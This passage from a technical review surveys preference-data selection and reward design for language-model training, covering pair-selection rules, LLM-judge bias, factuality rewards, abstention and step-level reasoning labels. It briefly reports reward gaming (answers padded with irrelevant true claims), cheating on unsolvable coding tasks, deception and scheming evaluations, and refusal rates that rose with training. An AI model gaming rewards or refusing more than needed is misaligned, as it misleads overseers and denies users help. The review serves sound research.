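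Two of the new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, estimate the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate, then select pairs with a large likely difference in quality. DTS, an older rule, selects two responses that are each likely to be the best. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The first column averages GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval, a test that uses programs to check whether a model follows instructions. The last column gives the result of training a reward model on the same pairs.

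| Rule for selecting pairs | Tests without an LLM judge | AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 7.7 | 31.6 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 8.3 | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 6.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 |
| Best against worst of 30 responses | 5.2 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Two random responses | 3.6 | 7.7 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's method | 2.5 | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| DTS | 1.9 | 3.7 | 22.4 |

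DTS found good responses, but the two in a pair were often too similar, and its pairs trained a worse model than random pairs did. High-quality responses are therefore not enough if they don't differ. An extreme difference was not ideal either. On IFEval, which does not use an LLM judge, pairing the best response with the worst lowered the score by 1.6 points, while DRTS raised it by 5.0. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' advice to avoid the lowest-scoring response.

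The Qwen3 rule did well with DPO, even though it required no judge. But its pairs trained a much weaker reward model than random pairs did, and its results dropped sharply when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with either IPO or SimPO, two related methods. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair compares the same two models.

Cai and colleagues studied only the rejected responses and found that smaller models supply better ones. Their chosen responses were GPT-4o programs that had passed the tests. For a 14-billion-parameter student, they gradually replaced rejected responses from a model of the student's own size with ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of generated programs that passed the tests rose from 59.73 to 63.28 per cent. In mathematics, using rejected responses from a 3-billion-parameter model improved the same student by 1.9 points. The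 finding shows how much the contrast between responses can matter when the quality of the chosen response is fixed, but it does not show that poor chosen responses are harmless.

When He and colleagues kept the margins similar, they found that higher-quality chosen responses helped. Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs of good responses taught little when there was no clear difference between them. Both results are consistent with a rule that first requires a moderate difference and then prefers the pair with the better chosen response. DRTS and DeltaUCB roughly follow this rule, because their chosen responses scored highly and their rejected ones were much weaker.

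A less useful pair can still improve a model. The 9.35-point gap in He and colleagues' experiment is between two trained models, so it does not show that the lower-scoring pairs made the starting model worse. None of Xiao and colleagues' 84 models fell below its starting point, even with poorly chosen pairs. Delta learning therefore contradicts only the stronger claim, assumed in filtered DPO, that a chosen response must be better than what the model can already write.

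That disagreement remains unresolved because the experiments differ in too many ways. Morimura and colleagues trained models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, using responses largely from the models themselves. Delta learning uses larger models and pairs from other sources. The choice of benchmark also matters, since He and colleagues found their largest gains on tests with LLM judges. Cai and colleagues cite *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by Pan and colleagues, which found that the quality of the chosen response often matters more than its contrast with the rejected response or the use of on-policy data. A direct test would vary quality and margin separately on the same prompts and score the results without an LLM judge.

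### Responses from the model itself or from others

He et al. got the best results from pairs that combined one response from the model being trained (on-policy) with one from another model (off-policy). On-policy responses reflect the model's own habits, while off-policy responses can be better than what it would write. The mixed pairs beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points on average and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56.

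Results were much worse when the researchers always put the model's own responses on the same side of the pair than when either response could win. The table shows results on two of the benchmarks. LiveBench uses questions with verifiable answers and does not use an LLM judge.

| Pairs | Arena-Hard | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before DPO | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| Either response can win | 34.7 | 25.5 |
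| The model's own response always wins | 27.6 | 20.5 |
| The other model's response always wins | 15.9 | 19.3 |

If the other model's answer is always the preferred one, the model being trained can predict every label by recognising its own writing, without learning what makes an answer good. DPO then makes the trained model's usual way of responding less likely, whether or not the response was good. He et al. suggest that models learn this kind of shortcut.

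This may help explain why the student's own failures were the least useful rejected responses in Cai and colleagues' experiments. To test a related explanation, they had each source model write eight candidate responses to a prompt, then selected rejected responses to which the student, before DPO, assigned either high or low probability. The two sets passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the student scored 63.14 per cent using the low-probability responses and 61.88 per cent using the high-probability ones.

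But under the Qwen3 rule, the preferred response also always comes from the same model, and the rule works well with DPO. The model being trained wrote neither response, so it cannot reduce the loss simply by rejecting its own style. Purely on-policy pairs can also work, as Xiao and colleagues found. The evidence against always rejecting the model's own responses is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

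Cai and colleagues' preference for unlikely rejected responses may also make models forget other skills. Kim and colleagues associate forgetting with pairs that have a likely chosen response and an unlikely rejected one. Cai and colleagues could not have detected such a loss, because they tested their students only on the kind of task they had trained them for, code or mathematics.

### When the judge shares the selector's tastes

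Most of these studies use one model to select the data and another to score the result. If both favour long, well-organised answers, training on the selected data will make the model write more of them, and its scores will rise even if its answers are no more accurate. The length adjustment in AlpacaEval 2 reduces the effect of length on scores, but it does not correct for tone or formatting.

The problem is most direct when the same model selects the data and judges the results, as in Morimura and colleagues' main measure. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o both to clean data and to judge some of the results. Yet even with GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o's cleaning of HelpSteer2 had a win-or-tie rate of 47 per cent against the uncleaned version, compared with 75 per cent for the reward models' majority vote. Using a different model as the judge may not remove the problem, because different models can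 share preferences.

These win-or-tie rates also make cleaning look better than it is, because ties count as successes. Two equally good models would both score above 50 per cent if any answers tied. Yeh and Li calculated each rate from only 200 prompts, so the margin of error is up to seven points.

He and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test can matter. They improved a dataset of 14,000 pairs in five steps and reported an average gain of 5.3 points. Three of the five benchmarks use LLM judges (MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard). The other two, LiveBench and the Eurus suite, mostly check answers against known solutions or by running code. Averaging the two groups separately gives the following gains in points:

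| Step | Tests with LLM judges | Tests with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response separately | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Use moderate margins | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Require high chosen scores | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Combine on-policy and off-policy responses | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Use prompts with a low variance in scores | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Total, before rounding | 7.6 | 1.9 |

Requiring high chosen scores helped far more on the tests with LLM judges than on those with checkable answers. Preference training may improve the usefulness and clarity of answers, which only a judge can assess, more than the ability to solve problems, so the difference does not prove that the judges were biased. But the case for selecting by quality is much weaker if the aim is correct answers. Requiring moderate margins was the only step that helped more on the tests with checkable answers.

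Several findings do not depend on LLM judges. Djuhera and colleagues used benchmarks with set answers or code tests. The Llama model scored 82.48 on GSM8K with UltraMix, compared with 79.48 with TuluDPO. Its largest gain was on TruthfulQA, from 56.78 to 63.32, but that result needs more caution because one of the source datasets, UltraFeedback, originally contained questions from the test. Cai and colleagues checked programs and mathematical answers automatically. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, DRTS and the Qwen3 rule remain the best two when AlpacaEval 2 is excluded, although their order reverses and the difference between them is too small to be meaningful.

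Whether detailed criteria seem to help can depend on the choice of test. A study by He and colleagues gave a judge a list of questions about each prompt, written by a smaller Llama model, and compared the resulting data with data from a judge that had only general guidelines. The detailed questions lowered the average across the five benchmarks by 0.9 points, and the researchers concluded that such questions do harm. But all of the loss came from the three tests with LLM judges. The score on the Eurus suite hardly changed, and the LiveBench score rose from 22.9 to 23.8. When Qwen2.5 72B judged the training data, the detailed questions raised the LiveBench score by more, from 20.7 to 23.3, but lowered the Eurus score by 0.85.

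## Training experiments on truthfulness

In most of the training experiments so far, a judge chose the better response based on an overall opinion. A program can instead check truthfulness by comparing a response's claims with an encyclopedia or web search results. Models trained on such checks usually made fewer false statements. But the results depend on how researchers turned the checks into a score, and on how that score treats an answer that says less or admits ignorance.

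### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A long answer can mix truth and error within one sentence. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist born in Paris in 1951. He was born in Paris, but in 1955, and he is a cellist. The paper therefore scores text with FActScore, in which one language model splits the text into claims that each state one fact, and a second model checks each claim against a Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports. Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography this way.

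Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was. Answer A makes ten claims and gets nine right, but it says that she was born in Kraków instead of Warsaw. Answer B makes only three claims, all of them right. The choice of rule decides which answer becomes the chosen one:

| Rule | Answer A (9 of 10) | Answer B (3 of 3) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| Number of claims supported | 9 | 3 | A |
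| One point per true claim, minus 2 per false claim | 7 | 3 | A |
| One point per true claim, minus 8 per false claim | 1 | 3 | B |
| Full marks only if nothing is false | 0 | 1 | B |
| Supported claims divided by total claims plus one | 0.82 | 0.75 | A |

Training a model to maximise the share of true claims gives it no incentive to add a doubtful claim to a fully correct answer, whereas training it to maximise the number of true claims always does. Rules with a fixed penalty per error fall in between. If each true claim earns one point and each false claim loses $c$ points, answer A, with nine true claims and one false, scores $9 - c$, and answer B, with three true claims and none false, scores 3. A therefore scores higher when $c$ is less than 6.

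The last rule comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which adds one to the total to avoid dividing by zero. This lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones, and here it reverses the order. The original version of FActScore also favours longer answers, because it penalises any answer with fewer than ten claims. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) leaves this penalty out.

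### Building pairs from the scores

Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people and paired them in every possible way, up to 45 pairs per person. In each pair, the higher-scoring biography became the chosen response. They did the same with answers to medical questions, then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO.

The experiments also used a score that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a small Llama model answers it 20 times. The score is the share of those answers that fall in the largest group of matching answers. It measures how consistently the model answers, not whether its answer matches the claim. If the model answers "cello" 18 times out of 20, a false claim that Ma plays the flute still scores 0.9. Averaged over a biography, the score therefore favours text about topics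 on which the model answers reliably.

The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer for Llama 2, as counted by FActScore.

| Training | Biographies: true, false | Share true | Medical answers: true, false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2, 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8, 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1, 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5, 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs scored by the model's confidence | 11.3, 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4, 4.8 | 70.4% |

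Both kinds of pairs reduced false claims, but only the Wikipedia pairs also increased true ones. Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the Wikipedia pairs and to measure the results, so they also asked people to check answers from the older Llama 1. These checkers found that accuracy rose from 58.2 to 84.6 per cent for biographies and from 66.2 to 83.8 per cent for medical answers. The medical gain was about 18 points by their count and 27 by FActScore, so the improvement was real but FActScore overstated it.

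Lin and colleagues tested how preference training affects truthfulness when the preference data is not checked for factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers (SFT), then used DPO on pairs of answers that the model itself had rated for how well they followed instructions. An LLM judge preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 72.9 per cent of the time. But the average number of false claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while true claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6.

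On fact-seeking questions from AlpacaEval, false claims also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer. True claims rose faster, so the share of true claims increased from 38.6 to 41.6 per cent. Looking only at that share, one would conclude that the training had made these answers more truthful, even though they contained more false claims.

A smaller experiment in the same work shows that training on correctly labelled pairs can make a model less truthful. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama model access to reference documents, which raised its share of true claims in biographies from 39.1 to 55.4 per cent. They used these biographies as chosen responses and ones written without documents as rejected responses. After DPO, the model's share of true claims fell from 35.7 to 23.5 per cent. When the model wrote both responses without documents and the one with the higher FActScore was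 chosen, the share rose from 37.9 to 41.6 per cent.

Lin and colleagues think the documents supplied facts the model did not know, so the training taught it to state things it didn't know. Their SFT results are consistent with this, though the difference was only about two points. The design of the pairs may also have contributed. The chosen response always came from the model with documents and the rejected one from the model without them, and He and colleagues found that DPO performs poorly when the model's own responses are always the rejected ones.

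Lin and colleagues' remedy, FLAME, first identifies prompts that call for facts. For these prompts, the SFT examples come from the model itself, and extra DPO pairs contrast its most and least factual responses. The final model followed instructions about as well as a model trained with ordinary DPO and made 28.5 false claims per biography instead of 35.0. The ordinary SFT model made slightly fewer before any preference training. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced false claims to 23.9 per biography, but that model won only 40.8 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model.

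Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a similar conflict with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled ten responses per prompt and paired the two whose shares of true claims differed most. The difference had to exceed 0.1, and the lengths had to be within about 10 per cent of each other, so the two answers about Marie Curie would not have formed a pair. After SFT and DPO, the average share of supported claims across six test sets rose from 45.0 to 67.8 per cent. But GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's only 37.8 per cent of the time, even though the training pairs were matched for length.

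Part of the problem is that DPO acts on whole responses. If B is chosen over A, training lowers the probability of A's nine true claims along with the false one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by checking each sentence. The model learns only from the correct sentences in the chosen response and the incorrect ones in the rejected response. In the Curie example, training would discourage only A's sentence about Kraków.

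### Rewarding true claims directly

More recent work often replaces fixed pairs with reinforcement learning and has a program check each new answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot b$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. The bonus $b$ is 1 if an LLM judge finds the answer better than a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 and $\mu$ at 0.1, A scores 0.84 and B 0.76 before any bonus. If B alone earns the bonus, it rises to 0.86 and wins.

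The researchers trained models with different parts of this reward. The win rate is against the original model.

| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and bonus | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
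| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding models for detail and for the share of their claims that were true gave the best factual scores but the worst answers, because models learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, one model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. Adding a bonus for better answers largely stopped this. The reward and the final scores came from the same claim-checking method, run with different models, and no person checked the results.

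*KnowRL* (2025) also checks the claims in a model's written reasoning. It splits the reasoning into single facts, compares them with a knowledge base and rewards supported reasoning. It gives separate rewards for format and a correct answer.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a checking model to compare the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and give a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, this cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 43.0 per cent, compared with 29.1 per cent for a reward based on the share of true claims. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the false-claim rate fell by 39.3 per cent and the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4 per cent, compared with a 22.8 per cent fall in AlpacaEval score with the share-based reward. The models kept nearly all their correct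 claims and dropped mainly false ones.

An all-or-nothing reward might favour very short answers, since B earns 1 and A earns 0. But the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages large changes in style, and the researchers stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10 per cent.

### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess instead of saying "I don't know" because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, even a wild guess has a positive expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

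Now suppose a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - c(1-p)$ from answering and zero from declining, so it should answer only if $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. The table gives the expected score from answering:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
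| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer if more than | 0% sure | 50% sure | 75% sure | 90% sure |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. They would make this change to existing mainstream tests, because another specialised test for false statements would have little influence compared with the many tests that reward guessing.

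Preference pairs can create the same incentive to guess. If right answers beat "I don't know" in the data but "I don't know" never beats a wrong answer, the model learns to always attempt an answer. The UltraFeedback-style honesty scale avoids this in principle, as long as the judge recognises the errors. Like a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it favours answering only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

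Raters often miss factual errors, and they tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did this with cautious answers and refusals. That study varied tone, not whether the model had good reason for doubt, so it does not show how people treat a well-founded "I don't know". Written rubrics can have a similar bias. Kalai and colleagues note that WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks they examined that gives partial credit, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

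Missed errors also weaken any penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 0, but raters mistake 40 per cent of wrong answers for right ones, about the rate that Wen and colleagues measured in one of their tasks before training. A wrong answer then scores $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ points on average, and guessing beats abstaining whenever the model is more than about 17 per cent sure, instead of 50 per cent. If raters missed half of all errors, guessing would be better whenever the model had any chance of being right.

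### Training models to decline

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of penalizing "I don't know", using short factual questions with known answers. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other was the same except that it gave 0 for "I don't know". The table shows averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which received retrieved documents with the questions.

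| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| "I don't know" scored as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| "I don't know" scored as zero | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The first reward almost eliminated "I don't know" responses and produced the most right answers. The second produced 7.8 points fewer right answers but also 28.9 points fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 27 per cent as much harm as a right answer does good. That is clearly the case in medicine but may not be in a trivia quiz.

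Without documents, the second reward cut wrong answers from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent, while right answers fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 per cent. Wei and colleagues also tried teaching the model by imitation to say "I don't know". They asked it each training question 256 times and, if it was never right, made "I don't know" the target answer. This produced more wrong answers (33.5 per cent) and far fewer right ones (19.9 per cent) than the second reward did.

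The fixed scores can also make a model decline too often. This kind of training samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. According to *KARL* (2026), groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals have the most influence on how a model learns to decline. Refusing always scores higher in such a group, so the model can learn to refuse before it has found the right answers it could give. Wei and colleagues' Llama model avoided this on average, since it still answered 63 per cent of questions when given documents. On their hardest set, without documents, it declined about three quarters of the questions.

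*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for declining to answer instead of fixing it at zero. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Chen, Asai and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward favours declining even more, because "I don't know" contradicts no document and so earns the same full point as a correct answer. Used alone, this reward would make declining the safest response to every question, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model counteracts that. With both in place, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave 44.4 per cent fewer wrong answers on PopQA, which asks about often obscure subjects, and 21.7 per cent fewer on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers told it to guess instead of declining, it was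 about as accurate as before, so training had not removed the knowledge.

### Truth and political lean

Training a reward model to prefer true statements over false ones can also teach it to prefer left-leaning statements. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, which GPT-3.5 had written to match in topic, style and length. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually larger in larger models.

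Political content in the training data is an unlikely cause of the political lean. The researchers found it in about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets, and removed what they found before training. They also tested whether style could be the cause, since a reward model could confuse false statements with right-leaning ones if, for example, both used more negations. They trained a simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain the result for that dataset but not for the other three.

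The left-leaning statements may also have been accurate more often. This might explain the lean on climate change, where the evidence is strong. But in the reward models trained on truth, the lean was several times larger on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about policy and values, and it reversed on taxation and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may bring political associations from their original training on internet text, but they leave the cause open. The statements may also carry biases from GPT-3.5.

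Three public reward models trained on ordinary human or AI preferences, including one by Cui and colleagues, also leaned left, so the lean is not specific to truthfulness data. The study tested only reward models and does not show how far a language model trained with one would shift.

### OpenAI's test of whether the trait generalises

The experiments so far mostly test models on the kind of question they trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked whether training on a trait changes behaviour elsewhere. They had a language model write realistic conversations for 15 traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. A truthful model should stay with "the strongest supportable claim rather than smoothing uncertainty into a cleaner story". Each conversation had its own criteria for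 a good response.

The researchers replaced 5 per cent of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that met the criteria, rather than using preference pairs. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the truthfulness score rose from 0.371 to 0.542. On 53 other evaluations, the model trained with these conversations did better on 44, 30 of them significantly, and significantly worse on 3.

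The most informative comparison used the same conversations and changed only the criteria. The model improved on seven of ten representative evaluations with the trait criteria, but did not improve significantly on any when the researchers rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. The prompts alone therefore do not explain the gains.

A model trained on the traits only in health conversations also did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

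Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. To separate the improvement from the increase in refusals, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, including truthfulness, where the gap was 0.167.

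But three of the tests closest to honesty hardly changed in that comparison. Scores for avoiding deception fell by 0.003 in written reasoning and rose by 0.011 in tasks with images, and the score for avoiding scheming rose by 0.002. The evidence that the training makes a model more honest, and not only more likely to refuse, is therefore stronger for conversations like those in the training data than for these tests. And because the researchers trained all 15 traits together, the gains elsewhere may come from traits such as caution or openness to correction as much as from truthfulness.

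## Training experiments on reasoning and instruction-following

A program can check some qualities of a response, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a reply stays within a 50-word limit. These checks take little compute, and a confident tone does not affect them. But a right answer can follow from wrong steps, and a reply of the right length can be useless. Researchers have therefore tried to select data by the steps as well as the answer, and to combine programs with LLM judges.

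### Pairs built from final answers

Developers can build reasoning pairs from answers alone by having a model write many solutions to a problem, then pairing one that reaches the known answer with one that does not. Pang, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B Chat this way in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), using about 7,500 problems from GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and the researchers formed ten pairs per problem. They left out problems with no wrong solution, and added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones so that problems the model never solved could still supply pairs. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The newly trained model wrote the solutions for the next round, for four rounds in total.

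Standard DPO made the correct solutions less likely as training went on, so Pang and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The added term is the usual SFT loss on the correct solution $y_w$, divided by the solution's length $|y_w|$. The researchers set its weight, $\alpha$, to 1. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test questions.

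| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| Standard DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% |
| The same with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| DPO with the added term, two rounds | 78.0% |
| DPO with the added term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The wrong solutions probably account for much of the gain over SFT, which made wrong solutions more likely along with the correct ones. Fresh solutions also helped, since a second round improved accuracy more than doubling the number of pairs in the first round did. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent. Llama 2 is a weak model by 2026 standards, so these results are a poor guide to how much a current model would improve.

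### Right answers from wrong steps

In these pairs the label depends only on the final answer. Suppose Anna buys three notebooks at 4 euros each and two pens at 3 euros each, and pays with a 20-euro note. A model writes three solutions to the question of how much change she gets:

| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the notebooks | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
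| Cost of the pens | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Total | 12 + 6 = 18 | 12 + 5 = 18 | 12 + 6 = 18 |
| Change | 20 − 18 = 2 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 20 − 18 = 3 |

Solution B makes two errors that cancel out, so an answer check accepts it along with A. The check rejects C, although C goes wrong only in the last line. It can therefore produce the pairs A over C and B over C, but never A over B. Training on B over C favours the correct subtraction, but also the wrong price for the pens and the wrong sum. Pang and colleagues' added term would make B's errors even more likely, because it raises the probability of the whole chosen solution.

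Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied such cases in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained by rewarding correct final answers. Four annotators, helped by an automated first pass, sorted the faults they found in solutions with the right answer:

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero | 34 |
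| Numerical coincidence | Turns 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct $x = 1003$ after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case in question | 18 |
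| Errors that do not matter | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

Mang and colleagues think memorised answers probably contribute to miracle steps, but their evidence is correlational. When they made the model give only a final answer, the correct one was among its 64 most likely answers for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of those with other faults.

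Stronger models had the same faults less often. The researchers picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers to these problems from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The problems were unusually prone to such faults, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which uses human annotations of solutions to olympiad problems, found that logical fallacies and guessing made up most of the faults.

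How often a right answer is judged to rest on unsound reasoning also depends on what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error in their written reasoning. In eight, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or corrected. In seven, it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that could not have changed the answer. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their conclusion.

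A strict filter would treat most of these solutions alike. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, instructs an LLM judge to mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even when the final answer is right. Solution B should fail this test. But a solution in which the model notices and corrects its mistake might also fail, and discarding it would remove an example of self-correction.

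### Labelling the steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, the largest early set of step labels. Human labellers at OpenAI marked each step of a model's solutions as positive, neutral or negative, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct, using only the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. A solution's score is the product of the predicted probabilities that its steps are correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and thirty give 0.55, so a longer solution scores lower even if no single step looks doubtful.

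Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, without training the model that wrote the solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

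A smaller experiment kept the solutions the same and changed only the labels. The reward model trained on a verdict for each step did best. The model trained on a single verdict for the whole solution, including its steps, came second, and the one trained on a check of the final answer came last. The whole-solution verdict probably beat the answer check because it could reject solutions like B. Part of the benefit of step labels therefore comes from rejecting such solutions, and the rest from showing where the error is.

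*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses step labels to build preference pairs. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in a solution with a wrong final answer, and the model then generates several continuations from the last correct step. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen response, and the original wrong step becomes the rejected one. The loss has the same form as in DPO, but $h$ now measures how much more likely a single step has become, given the problem and the correct steps before it.

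In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. Both solutions correctly reduce this to finding the remainder of −2505. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, which leads to the answer 6. The chosen step divides by 12 and finds the correct remainder, 3. Training does not target the shared steps, but the chosen step differs from the rejected one in more than correctness. It is also longer and uses another method, so the model may learn to prefer division over repeated addition, which would also have worked without the arithmetic error.

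This procedure can still select a wrong step because it checks only whether the continuation ends in the right answer. If the model continued from the cost of the notebooks in Anna's problem, it could write B's remaining steps and end with the right answer, 2, so "2 × 3 = 5" would become the chosen step. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend that a person or GPT-4 also check the chosen steps.

Later methods often skip the human or GPT-4 check and label steps automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common approach, which is to sample several continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses at least eight continuations. Because the label measures only whether a step leads to the right answer, an invalid step can pass. This approach would usually catch B's wrong price for the pens, since most continuations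 would add 12 and 5 correctly and end with 3. But it would approve "12 + 5 = 18", because any competent continuation from a total of 18 gives the right change.

Checks of automatic labels give mixed results. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers reviewed 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10 per cent. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

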